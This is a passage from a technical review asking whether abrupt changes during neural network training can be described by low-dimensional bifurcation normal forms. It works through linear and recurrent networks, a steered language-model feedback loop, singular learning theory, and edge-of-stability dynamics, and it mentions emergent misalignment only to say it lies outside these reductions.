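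The two-variable example shows why both details help. At (0.01, 0.5), the x-direction holds 99.75% of the gradient's squared length. A 99% threshold would therefore keep only x and miss y, the direction that matters, while a 99.9% threshold would keep both. With a line search and no noise, even the 99% threshold works, because a single well-chosen step takes x to zero. The whole gradient then lies along y, so the rule selects y.

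So a small subspace can be enough at each step if the researcher can choose a new one every time. The few-modes view requires a stronger result, because a normal form uses the same one or two variables throughout a change in behavior. If the gradient stays in each direction only briefly, it could pass through a large number of directions over a whole training run.

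## The case for deriving each reduction: linear networks, recurrent networks and language-model loops

Researchers have derived and tested the kind of reduction that the third view requires in three settings: linear networks, small recurrent networks and a language model that reads its own output. All three are much simpler than the training of a large model, but they show what a sound reduction involves and how much of a sudden change it can explain.

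### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so in effect it multiplies the input by ab. Suppose the correct factor is s, the strength of the signal in the data. Training with weight decay then minimizes

L = (s − ab)²/2 + w(a² + b²)/2,

where w is now a single number, the strength of the weight decay. Under gradient flow the two weights follow

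da/dt = b(s − ab) − wa

db/dt = a(s − ab) − wb.

Adding and subtracting these equations separates the modes:

d(a + b)/dt = (s − w − ab)(a + b)

d(a − b)/dt = −(s + w − ab)(a − b).

Near a = b = 0 the product ab is negligible, so the sum grows at rate s − w and the difference decays at rate s + w. At w = s the sum's growth rate is zero and the difference's decay rate is 2s. This resting state therefore has one critical mode and a spectral gap, so the center manifold theorem gives an equation in one variable. The center manifold is the line a = b, because weights that start equal stay equal.

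Let u = ab, the part of the signal learned so far. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) − 2wu. On the line a = b, a² + b² equals 2u, which leaves

du/dt = 2u(s − w − u).

Setting x = 2u and m = 2(s − w) turns this equation into the transcritical normal form, dx/dt = mx − x². If the weight decay w exceeds s, u returns to zero and the network learns nothing. If w is below s, zero is unstable and u settles at s − w.

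The amount learned changes gradually across the threshold, but learning is slow near it. With s = 1 and w = 0.9, the network eventually learns a tenth of the signal, and a small u grows by a factor of e every 1/(2(s − w)) = 5 time units. At w = 0.99, the same growth takes 50 time units. Exactly at the threshold, u eventually falls as 1/(2t) rather than exponentially.

On the same line, the weight a obeys da/dt = a(s − w − a²), the normal form of a pitchfork bifurcation. The weights (a, b) and (−a, −b) compute the same function, so the two mirror-image states can't be distinguished by measuring only the output. As in the earlier example with x and y, the same event has two normal forms, depending on which quantity is measured.

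Setting a = b is a reasonable approximation if there is weight decay or the weights start small. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance a² − b² toward zero at rate 2w. Without weight decay, the imbalance stays constant, but two weights that both start below 0.03 have an imbalance below 0.001, which is negligible once a² and b² are near 1.

With 1,000 hidden units instead of one, a and b become lists of 1,000 numbers, and u is their dot product. At w = s, 1,000 modes become critical together, so the theorem alone would leave an equation in 1,000 variables. One variable is still enough, because rotating both lists together changes neither the output nor the weight-decay penalty. The critical modes are copies of one another, and u follows the same equation as before.

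This exact symmetry makes many critical directions harmless. A nonlinear network's bulk also contains many nearly flat directions, but symmetry can't make all of them harmless. Moving along a symmetry leaves the output unchanged, whereas Song and colleagues' networks lowered their loss by moving through the bulk.

### Sudden learning with no threshold crossed

Now set the weight decay to zero and leave it there. The equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − u), and its solution from a starting value u₀ is

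u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

| Signal strength s | Starting value u₀ | Time at which half the signal is learned | Time taken to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 58 | 22 |

A smaller initial value u₀ lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise, so when u₀ is small enough, the learning curve looks like a long plateau followed by a jump. No control parameter changes to cause the jump. The point u = 0 is unstable from the start of training, and the network takes a long time to move away because it starts so close to that point.

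A loss curve alone can't distinguish this from a bifurcation, but repeating the run with smaller starting values can. If the controls are constant and the jump moves later by the same amount for every tenfold reduction in the starting value, the cause is escape. For the strong signal in the table, each tenfold reduction delays the jump by about 1.15 time units.

If one network learns both signals independently from u₀ = 0.001, it acquires the strong one at about t = 3.5 and the weak one at about t = 23. The weak signal accounts for only 0.005 of the initial loss of 0.505. Any behavior that depends on the weak signal would therefore appear late, with almost no visible change in the loss.

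### Deeper networks can jump

Adding a third weight changes the type of transition. With output factor abc and all three weights equal, the same steps give

da/dt = a(sa − a⁴ − w).

For very small a, only the term −wa matters, so zero is stable at every positive weight decay. A nonzero resting state requires w = sa − a⁴. When s = 1, the right-hand side peaks at about 0.47, when a = 0.63. Below w = 0.47 there are two nonzero states, the larger stable and the smaller unstable. They merge and vanish in a fold at w = 0.47. At the fold, the two modes in which the weights differ from one another decay at rate 2w, or about 0.94, so there is again one critical mode, with a gap between its decay rate and the others.

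Suppose an engineer trains this network without weight decay and then slowly raises the weight decay w. The learned factor a³ declines from 1 to 0.25 and then collapses to zero. Lowering w again does not restore it, because the zero state remains stable. This dependence on history, called hysteresis, does not occur in the two-weight network.

The state with the lowest loss changes earlier, at w = 0.40, where the learned factor is 0.5. Noise-free training doesn't switch there because the learned state is still a local minimum. Predicting a jump therefore requires specifying whether it occurs in the lowest-loss network or in the network that training produces.

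Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that depth has this effect in wider linear networks, including ones with random noise in their hidden units. They treat the lowest achievable loss as a function of the weight decay and look for discontinuities in its derivatives. Linear regression, which has no hidden layer, has none. With one hidden layer, the second derivative is discontinuous where the weight decay equals the strength of the correlation between input and label, and the weights grow from zero as the square root of the distance from that point. With two or more hidden layers, the first derivative is discontinuous and the weights jump.

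The lowest achievable loss varies continuously with weight decay at any finite depth, including in nonlinear networks. A plot of it would show only a kink where the weights change abruptly.

Ziyin and Ueda's experiments matched the theory, and networks with the smooth tanh nonlinearity had the same types of transition. The argument relies on approximating the network by a linear one near zero, so it may not apply to ReLU, a common nonlinearity with a corner at zero. As hysteresis implies, networks with two hidden layers reached different final losses depending on whether their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.01, and this held across a wide range of weight decay.

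In another experiment, they started networks at zero and added noise to gradient descent. The deeper network's loss rose slightly and then fell steeply. They interpret this as the network crossing a ridge out of a local minimum. So noise can produce a plateau and a drop even when the starting state is stable and the controls are fixed.

They summarize the transition by one order parameter, the size of the last layer's weights. They count a quantity as an order parameter if minimizing some function of it reproduces the lowest loss at every weight decay. This definition concerns the best solutions and does not guarantee that the quantity follows an equation of its own during training, so their reduction describes the outcomes of training more completely than the path to them.

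### One transition for each signal

Real data contain more than one signal. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) analyzes linear networks with any number of inputs, outputs and layers. It describes the data by the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each singular value of this matrix is the strength of one signal, and the corresponding singular vectors give its direction.

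Their exact results require alignment, meaning that the correlations among the inputs must share the same directions. If the network's singular vectors have also aligned with these directions, the loss separates into one term per signal and each signal follows its own equation. The two-weight and three-weight examples are the simplest cases. The table applies the formulas of Ladewig and colleagues to their example with three signals and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

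| Signal strength | One hidden layer: network learns the signal below w = | Two hidden layers: lowest-loss solution includes the signal below w = | Two hidden layers: learned state vanishes above w = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

One variable describes each transition, but describing all three takes three variables, and describing a network that learns 1,000 signals takes 1,000. The strongest evidence that one variable can describe an event is therefore of little use for estimating how many variables the whole history requires.

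The same sequence can appear over the course of training. Without weight decay, a linear network that starts near zero lingers at a series of saddle points, having learned one more signal at each, the strongest first. Ladewig and colleagues show that, in networks with at least two hidden layers, weak weight decay turns these saddles into local minima where training can stop. Lowering the weight decay and training for longer therefore reveal the same partial solutions in the same order. The transitions involve bifurcations only when the weight decay changes; with longer training, the network escapes from one saddle after another.

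Under realistic conditions, the input correlations may not line up with the signals. The learned directions then rotate as the weight decay changes, and the equations for different signals no longer separate, although the cascade still appears in numerical solutions. With limited data, the thresholds also vary slightly from sample to sample, so averaging over many networks gives a smooth transition even if each network has a sharp one.

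Nonlinear networks follow the theory only partly. A tanh network trained on Gaussian data stayed close to the linear prediction, but a linear network is already optimal for such data. A more demanding test used a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST digits. When the weight decay was above about 0.02, the layers had similar effective ranks, which jumped at the transitions. Below 0.02, the ranks diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly. Ladewig and colleagues conclude that a linear description fails there. Weaker weight decay also allows more accurate networks, so the derivation covers the first, crude features a network can learn better than it covers the finer ones.

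### How a bifurcation in the activations steers training

In the linear networks, the threshold is in how the weights change during training. Hazelden and Shea-Brown instead study what gradient descent does as a recurrent network's activations pass through a bifurcation.

The analysis centers on the parameter-to-state Jacobian, D_θh, a table with one row for each recorded activation at each time step and starting state, and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the row's activation changes with the column's weight. Gradient descent multiplies the errors in the activations by this table to get the weight update, so the table determines which errors can be corrected quickly.

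Near an isolated bifurcation they replace the table by a much simpler one:

D_θh ≈ (dx/dm ⊗ v) D_θm.

From right to left, a change in the weights θ alters m, the distance from the threshold. The change in m alters x, the size of the critical mode, by a different amount at each time step. The change in x moves the activations along one fixed direction v. The symbol ⊗ combines the time course with the direction. The weights act only through the single number m, so the simplified table has rank one. A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time version of a Hopf bifurcation, needs rank two because its mode has two components.

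The simplification works because the effect of m builds up over time. In the linear case, x(t) = (1 + m)ᵗx(0), and therefore

dx/dm = t(1 + m)^(t−1) x(0).

At m = −0.1 this sensitivity peaks at about 3.9 times x(0) and falls to 0.003 times x(0) by step 100. At m = 0 it keeps growing and reaches 100 times x(0) at step 100. Close enough to the threshold, this effect outweighs everything else in the table.

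The theorem makes "close enough" precise. If S is the overall size of dx/dm, then

relative error ≤ ε + M₁/S + M₂/(kS).

The first term, ε, bounds how much the other modes move with the critical mode, and it vanishes as the activations approach the resting state at the bifurcation. M₁ bounds the remaining direct effect of m on the activations. M₂ bounds the effect of weight changes that leave m unchanged, and k is the smallest influence that the weights have on m. If M₁, M₂ and k stay within fixed limits while S grows, the last two terms vanish. This bound is more useful than a general appeal to low dimension because a researcher can in principle estimate each term for a given network and find which one makes the approximation inaccurate.

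To test the formula, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built recurrent networks with 32 units and 1,056 weights and biases. Each network contained one chosen bifurcation, with its critical mode mixed into a background of random, stable modes. They calculated the full Jacobian at 14 distances from the threshold and compared it with the formula's prediction, which they derived from the critical mode without fitting it to the Jacobian. The table gives averages over five random constructions at the closest distance, where the control parameter was 0.0002 from its threshold.

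| Bifurcation | Predicted rank | Measured effective rank | Error in the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1 | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1 | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1 | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2 | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The errors fell sharply as the networks approached the threshold, as the theorem predicts. The test confirms that the mathematics holds even when units are densely coupled. But the researchers had built the spectral gap into these networks, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a clean separation. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

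### When one skill's gain harms another

The rank-one formula has a consequence for networks that learn several tasks. Let gᵢ measure how well the error on task i lines up with the critical response, let g be the sum over all tasks, and let c measure how strongly the weights influence m. Near the bifurcation, the loss on task i changes at the rate

−c gᵢ g.

Suppose two tasks have g₁ = 3 and g₂ = −1, and c = 1. Then g = 2, so the first loss falls at rate 6 while the second rises at rate 2. The total loss still falls at rate 4, so gradient descent is working correctly. The second task gets worse because both errors must pass through the same bottleneck, and the larger one determines the direction of the update.

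Hazelden and Shea-Brown observed this in a recurrent network that had to learn two behaviors. It had to settle at one of two resting points from some starting states and into a repeating orbit from others. It learned the resting points abruptly, near training step 8,800. Its loss on the orbit rose at about the same time and stayed high for much longer. The network eventually learned both behaviors, so a lack of capacity does not explain the conflict. For most of the main events, the formula predicted the changes in the two losses closely, though a few predictions were far off.

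They also tried to stabilize training by rescaling the steps along the most sensitive directions. Rescaling along one direction left large spikes in the loss, while rescaling along three removed them. They don't claim to know which bifurcation each direction belongs to, but the result suggests that modeling part of the training takes more than one variable, even for this small task.

The formula is also useful only for forecasting the next stretch of training, because it is not a closed equation for the whole run. It implies that m changes at rate −cg, but both c and g depend on the rest of the weights, so a researcher has to recompute them as training proceeds.

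Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that the approximation may fail when several bifurcations occur close together, when the critical mode interacts strongly with others, or when changing inputs drive the transition. In a network trained on 15 tasks, they varied an input signal in one memory task and found that the Jacobian was largest over the same range in which a single resting state gave way to a ring of nearly neutral ones. The peak located the change correctly, but a ring of neutral states is not among the five isolated events the theorem covers. They add that slow regions in the dynamics can produce similar peaks without a bifurcation.

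Closely spaced events are probably the most serious of these problems for large models. A language model learns many things during the same stretch of training, and there is no obvious reason for their thresholds to be well separated.

### A language model that reads its own average output

Jones shows that a reduction can also work inside a full pretrained transformer. The system is the feedback loop introduced earlier, which turns one input vector x into the next:

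F(x) = Σ pₜ(x)eₜ.

Here eₜ is the vector for token t, pₜ(x) is the probability the model gives that token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gave "it" a probability of 0.7 and "there" a probability of 0.3, the next input would lie between the vectors for the two words, at a point that no written text could produce. Some recent reasoning methods feed back such mixtures.

The loop's derivative shows where temperature and steering act. It is the product of three factors: the inverse temperature 1/T, the covariance of the token vectors under the model's predicted probabilities, and the derivative of the transformer. At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that the loop always settles to a single resting state. At a very low temperature, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, so the covariance almost vanishes. Small differences can grow at temperatures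 in between, where several tokens compete, and steering changes which tokens those are.

The main steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. At a strength of 0.07, its length is 7% of a typical activation's. The vector's meaning seems to matter little for whether the loop becomes chaotic. In one scan of temperature and steering strength, 6.8% of settings were chaotic with the philosophy vector, compared with 7.6% to 12.5% for three random vectors of the same length.

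For many settings, the loop settles into a cycle that corresponds to a repeated text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, one cycle alternates between "is" and "it". At one temperature, this cycle exists up to a steering strength of 0.062798, where it disappears in a fold bifurcation.

To derive the normal form, Jones followed every second step of the loop, so that the cycle became a resting point. Let y be the position along the critical direction and δ the amount by which the steering strength exceeds the threshold. Then

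y → y + Aδ + By²,

with A = −4.83 and B = −25.4. Both numbers come from the first and second derivatives of the transformer, with no fitting to its trajectories. At the fold, the next-slowest mode shrinks to 3.7% of its size in each two-step round. An equation in one variable can therefore stand in for 896.

Just past the fold, the loop still moves slowly where the cycle used to be. Jones placed the loop at one end of this bottleneck and counted the rounds it took to reach the other. Treating the steps as a smooth flow gives an approximate count of

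n = 2 arctan(0.1/κ)/κ, where κ = √(ABδ).

| Distance past the fold, δ | Smooth formula | Repeated normal form | Full transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 143.8 | 144 | 144 |
| 0.00001 | 70.4 | 71 | 71 |
| 0.00003 | 33.8 | 34 | 34 |
| 0.0001 | 13.2 | 14 | 14 |

### Forecasts fixed in advance

The agreement above comes from the fold Jones used to develop the explanation. Jones then found four other folds in the same model and wrote down forecasts before running the test trajectories. Each fold had 12 tests, with three starting positions at each of four distances past the threshold.

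In the first stage, the main forecast came from iterating the normal form step by step. It was within one round of the true count in 23 of 24 cases, but the smooth formula was within one round in all 24, so Jones made the smooth formula the main forecast for the second stage. In that stage, it succeeded in all 12 cases at one fold but only 6 of 12 at the other. Over both stages, the smooth formula succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and the step-by-step version in 39.

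The six failures came from a cycle of period 6. The transformer crossed the first half of the bottleneck faster than predicted, and its counts were 3.1% to 5.2% too low. Higher-order terms in the equation or curvature of the center manifold could explain this, but the test does not distinguish between them.

These results are strong, but a margin of one round is generous for very short passages, and seven of the first 24 forecasts were for five rounds or fewer. Jones had also already found the folds by scanning the model and tracking its cycles, so the forecasts covered only how long the loop stays near them. Nobody predicted from the weights alone that the folds existed.

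When the loop runs freely, it leaves the bottleneck and later returns. Given the point of re-entry, the normal form predicted the length of the next slow phase with a typical bias of 4% to 8%, although single phases differed from the prediction by as much as 71%. It can't predict the point of re-entry, which depends on the whole map. The linear networks had the same limitation, since a simple equation for one event did not provide a simple equation for the whole history.

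Other measurements in the small model also suggest low-dimensional behavior. As the steering strength changed, one cycle doubled its period nine times. The intervals between successive doublings shrank by a ratio that reached 4.6688, close to the value of 4.6692 known from one-variable maps with a single smooth hump. Computer-assisted proofs established that two stable cycles, of periods 2 and 3, exist at identical settings, including the same steering vector and temperature. The text the model ends up repeating can therefore depend on where the loop starts.

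The low dimension appeared only over a whole cycle, where the map suppressed nearly every direction but one. In a single step, the second-strongest stretching was between 11% and 90% of the strongest. A researcher who measured the dimension of one update could therefore miss a valid reduction, just as an aligned gradient can suggest a reduction that doesn't exist.

Jones scanned 15 models with up to 72 billion weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, 20.8% of the settings scanned were chaotic, with periodic windows among them. In Qwen2.5-72B, Jones confirmed chaos at only six of 1,024 settings. Such transitions therefore occur in large models too. But all 48 forecasts come from the model with half a billion weights, so the accuracy of the normal form in larger models is unknown.

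### Why the loop is neither a chat nor a training run

Besides having a growing context, ordinary generation is usually random. At each step, the model draws one token according to its predicted probabilities instead of averaging over all possible tokens. This randomness directly affects the reduction. At the smallest distance from the fold that Jones tested this way, slow phases lasted an average of 120 steps with exact averaging, but 7.8 steps when the input was an average of eight randomly sampled tokens. With a single sampled token, as in a chat, slow phases became rare.

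Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at a third of the temperatures tested when its context held only its last averaged vector, and at more than four fifths when its context held the last 8 or 16.

Little evidence so far suggests that the loop's regime matters for normal answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty. Jones did not test any safety property and states that this kind of instability is not evidence of misalignment.

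The difference from training is more basic, because the weights in Jones's loop never change. If fine-tuning shifted a model's activations by the same vector, it could carry the loop across the same fold. But the normal form has no term for how training changes the weights, so it can't predict whether that shift would happen or how quickly. Emergent misalignment is outside this reduction both because it develops through training and because it appears in ordinary sampled text.

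## Whether the steep directions are the ones a reduction must keep

A few-mode reduction keeps the modes that change slowly and eliminates those that settle quickly. Under gradient flow, a small displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ shrinks as e^(−λt), so the steepest directions settle first.

| Curvature λ | Time to shrink by a factor of e | Share left after 1 time unit | Share left after 10 time units |
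|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | practically none | practically none |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

After 10 time units only the flattest displacement is left, so an equation for what happens next has to describe that displacement. By this reasoning, a reduction would first remove the steep subspace that Gur-Ari and colleagues found. The reduction of the two-weight linear network, for example, dropped the difference between the weights, which is the steepest direction, and kept their sum, whose curvature passes through zero at the threshold.

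A reduction that eliminates a steep direction must still include its effect on the slow ones. The steep coordinate settles at a value that depends on the slow coordinates, and from then on it can be computed from them instead of being predicted separately. In the first worked example, y settled at x², which supplied the −x³ term of the pitchfork.

### Few constraints leave many neutral modes

By the same argument, a task with a low intrinsic dimension can still need many variables in a center manifold reduction. In the toy task with ten constraints on 1,000 weights, if the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the constraints, the Hessian at a solution has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 990 of zero. Displacements along the ten steep directions decay almost at once, while displacements along the other 990, which are neutral, neither grow nor decay. Applying the center manifold theorem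 would therefore give an equation in 990 variables.

For a fixed number of weights, a lower intrinsic dimension means more neutral modes, or flat directions. The fully connected MNIST network has an intrinsic dimension of 750, so the arithmetic from the toy example would give it about 198,000 flat directions. That arithmetic applies only roughly here, because the intrinsic dimension was measured with a 90% performance threshold.

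Defenders of the few-modes view can reply that neutral directions don't matter if they have no effect on behavior. This holds exactly in the toy task, where the ten group sums follow equations of their own, ds/dt = −100(s − target), and nothing else moves. But all ten sums approach their targets at rate 100, so the reduced system has no mode near a threshold and no sudden change to explain.

A neutral direction can be dropped if moving along it changes neither the behavior of interest nor the future of the variables that are kept. The rotations in the wide linear network met both conditions, but a direction can leave the training loss unchanged and still fail either one. Two solutions that fit the training examples equally well can answer other questions differently, and training can proceed differently around them. For example, the loss L = (1 − ab)²/2 is zero along the curve ab = 1, and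 the curvature across that curve is a² + b², which is 2 at the point (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The network computes the same function at both points. With a learning rate η of 0.03, the stability threshold 2/η is about 67, so gradient descent can settle near the first point but not the second.

### What singular learning theory adds

Watanabe's singular learning theory is a statistical theory of models in which many weight settings are equally good. It measures degeneracy (roughly, how much freedom the weights have at a minimum) by the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls approximately as ε^c, where c is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of w² in one weight, the allowed range of w is proportional to √ε, so c = 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, c = 1/4, and for a perfectly flat direction, c = 0. The toy task has c = 5, half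 its number of constraints.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that the Hessian gives zero curvature both for w⁴ at its minimum and for a perfectly flat direction. In training, a weight displaced along a flat direction never returns. Under the loss w⁴, it returns slowly, because gradient flow gives dw/dt = −4w³, which is, up to scale, the pitchfork equation at its threshold. A displacement of 0.1 takes 37.5 time units to halve, and one of 0.01 takes 3,750. Counting near-zero eigenvalues therefore can't show how many directions are perfectly flat.

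Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small transformers, and used plateaus in its curve to divide training into stages. One, a language model with about 3 million weights, had five stages. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and then built the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Most of the stages coincided with a visible change in structure or behavior, and runs from other random starting weights gave similar divisions. In the other transformer, which learned linear regression from examples in its input, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries.

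This is some of the best evidence that degeneracy has something to do with behavior. It doesn't supply a reduced equation, because the coefficient is a measure of the landscape around the weights and nobody has shown that it determines its own change. The theory's account of sudden transitions also concerns Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weights in the light of n examples. The favored region is the one with the lowest value of

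n × loss + c log n.

Suppose region A's loss is 0.01 higher than region B's, but its coefficient is 5 lower. Inference favors A up to about 4,170 examples and B after that. Both regions exist throughout, so this change resembles the switch in the three-weight network's lowest-loss state. Ordinary training didn't follow that switch, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between inference and ordinary training is not yet understood.

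Noise is one possible connection between the steep directions and movement along the flat ones. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with strong attraction to zero loss and equal random noise in every direction. A simple case is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. The gradient is zero on the x-axis, but the weights still drift along it. Noise moves y back and forth, and because the valley is wider where x is small, the average effect is a pull of −2/x toward the origin. The pull's strength grows from 2 at x = 1 to 20 at x = 0.1. The weights eventually reach the y-axis, where the coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2, and stay there.

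Neutral directions can thus drift slowly and systematically, and a reduction that had discarded them would miss this. Larsson derives the drift as a candidate limit but does not prove that the full process converges to it. The analysis also excludes networks with ReLU units, and mini-batch noise is not equal in all directions. Neutral directions can also affect training without noise. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (2026) notes that at unusually degenerate points more weight directions leave the function unchanged, which constrains how training can move nearby.

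One number can sometimes summarize many flat directions. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (2026) derives such a description for a linear model that learns tasks from examples in its prompt. The model's prediction error peaks sharply when the number of pretraining samples equals the number of learnable parameters. The single number, called the order parameter, is closely related to the fraction of flat directions and grows in proportion to the distance from that point. With 1,000 parameters and 900 samples, for example, at least a tenth of the directions are flat. Numerical solutions agree well with the theory. But the control variable is the amount of data, so the theory describes how the outcome of learning depends on dataset size, not a jump during a single run.

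### At the edge of stability, the steepest direction is critical

Because gradient descent takes finite steps, the very steepest directions can also be critical. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is 0.99999 for a curvature λ of 0.001 and −1 for a curvature of 200. When the sharpness reaches 200, the flattest and steepest directions are both critical, and the ones in between settle.

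Real training reaches this point and stays there. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer on a subset of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector, and the loss rose. The network moved to a region with sharpness below 200 rather than diverging, the swings died down, and the cycle began again.

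*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains the recovery by expanding the loss to third order. If the weights are displaced by x along the top eigenvector, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Each step therefore also moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers sharpness, by an amount proportional to x².

A loss in two variables is enough to see this:

L = yx²/2 − εy.

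Here x is the steep direction, y is the position along the valley, and the sharpness on the valley floor is y itself. Gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηy)x

y → y + η(ε − x²/2).

While x is small, y rises by ηε per step. Once y passes 2/η, x starts to grow, and when x² exceeds 2ε, y falls again. With η = 0.01 and ε = 1, the two balance at y = 200, with x alternating between +1.41 and −1.41. If they start slightly off this balance, they circle it about once every 440 steps. At the balance, the gradient is 283 along x and zero along y, so it lies entirely in the steep direction even without mini-batch noise. Song and colleagues identified this mechanism as the other source of alignment.

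### The flip, and what pulls training toward it

For a fixed position along the valley, the event at 2/η is a flip bifurcation. Whether it is gentle depends on the shape of the loss across the valley. For a loss f in one variable with its minimum at zero, the relevant quantity is

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗.

If this quantity is positive, the weights can settle into a small, stable alternation just past the threshold. It is +2 for the loss log cosh x, which flattens out away from its minimum. The loss x²/2 + x⁴ gets steeper instead and gives −24, so the weights have no stable alternation to settle into.

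Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, used this to describe whole training runs with two numbers. One is the error p on a single training example. The other, q, is the stability threshold divided by the sharpness (exactly so at a minimum), so q below 1 means that the network is past the edge. For small learning rates, p approximately follows

p → p(1 − 2r(p)/q), where r(p) = ℓ′(p)/p

and ℓ is the loss as a function of the error. When q = r(p), each step simply reverses the sign of p. With the log cosh loss, an error of 1 alternates between +1 and −1 when q = 0.76. Runs from different starting weights all moved onto the curve q = r(p) and slid along it toward p = 0 and q = 1, the bifurcation point.

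This is a successful reduction to two variables. Song and Yun proved the alignment only for a two-layer linear network and a single nonlinear neuron, each trained on one example, but they also observed it in wide and deep networks. The two variables don't determine the weights, though. Training also changes q, whereas a control parameter is usually set from outside. An ordinary normal form treats its parameter as given, so it would leave out the feedback that keeps the system at the threshold.

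*A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) extends the analysis to networks whose minima form a surface. The steepest direction has multiplier −1 and every direction along the surface has multiplier +1, so the center manifold includes all of them. Under certain conditions, the weights alternate between the two sides of the valley while drifting along it toward lower sharpness, and gradient descent converges from a close enough start even when the learning rate is exactly at the threshold. The proof assumes that the top eigenvalue is unique and that every direction with zero curvature lies along the surface of minima. A direction in which the loss grows like w⁴ would violate the second assumption.

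The reason the sharpness rises to the threshold is less settled. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) derives a formula for the change in loss at each step and argues that its sum over a run forces the curvature toward 2/η from any starting point. Two months later, Gan still lists the rise as unexplained.

### Averaging the steep directions away

Cohen and colleagues avoid following the swings at all. They average over them and obtain what they call a central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the edge, it is

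dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w is again the list of all weights and σ² is the variance of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so it can be calculated without simulating the oscillation. In the two-variable example that value is 2ε, which matches the balance found above. For the vision transformer, the flow stayed close to the true path through weight space, while gradient flow moved steadily away from it. The calculated σ² also matched the measured variance.

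The central flow is probably the most accurate theory of training in ordinary networks, and it supports the fast-versus-slow argument. The steep directions are critical, but because they oscillate quickly, they affect the long-run path only through their variance. Averaging over the oscillation leaves an equation for all the other directions, with as many variables as the network has weights. *Edge Flow* (2026) presents a rival model with three coupled equations for the oscillation's center, direction and size. The center and the direction are each as long as the full list of weights, so the three equations contain far more than three variables.

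*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow from a more explicit assumption, that the valley is much steeper across than along. If ε is the steepness along the valley divided by the steepness across it, the swings take about 1 step, the rise and fall of the sharpness about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The derivation is formal, in that it matches terms of equal size without bounding the error, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong support.

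### Several eigenvalues at once

In the vision transformer, a second eigenvalue reached the edge after about 700 steps, and Cohen and colleagues say that having several there is more common than having one. With k eigenvalues at the edge, Berthier's equations for the fluctuations have k variables for the swings and k(k + 1)/2 for the curvatures and their couplings. That makes 2 variables for one eigenvalue, 5 for two and 65 for ten, not counting the slow directions.

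The cycles in Berthier's examples gradually die down to a steady alternation with one eigenvalue but persist with two. The reason is geometrical. Suppose holding both curvatures in place requires swings of variance 1 in each of two directions, with no correlation between them. At any moment the swing is a single vector, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), whose two components are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated. The weights can produce the required average only by moving among such vectors, so in general no steady state exists. Cohen and colleagues report that the resulting motion is often chaotic.

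A one-variable flip equation is therefore valid only while a single eigenvalue is at the edge. After that, the average path may still be predictable, but the fine-grained dynamics are no longer usefully low-dimensional.

The theory also fits the optimizers used for large models less closely. The central flow covers full-batch training. Researchers have seen similar dynamics in mini-batch training, but extending the central flow to it is an open problem. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that when a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with several full-batch optimizers, including Adam, the observed thresholds deviated systematically from the standard formula.

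### Does the edge explain any change in conduct?

The nearest link is to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) cites earlier work that connected grokking with "slingshots", a form of instability at the edge of stability. But grokking is a change in ability on a small task, which is quite different from a chatbot becoming malicious. Cohen and colleagues tested their flows against loss curves, sharpness and distances in weight space, none of which measures a model's behavior in that sense.

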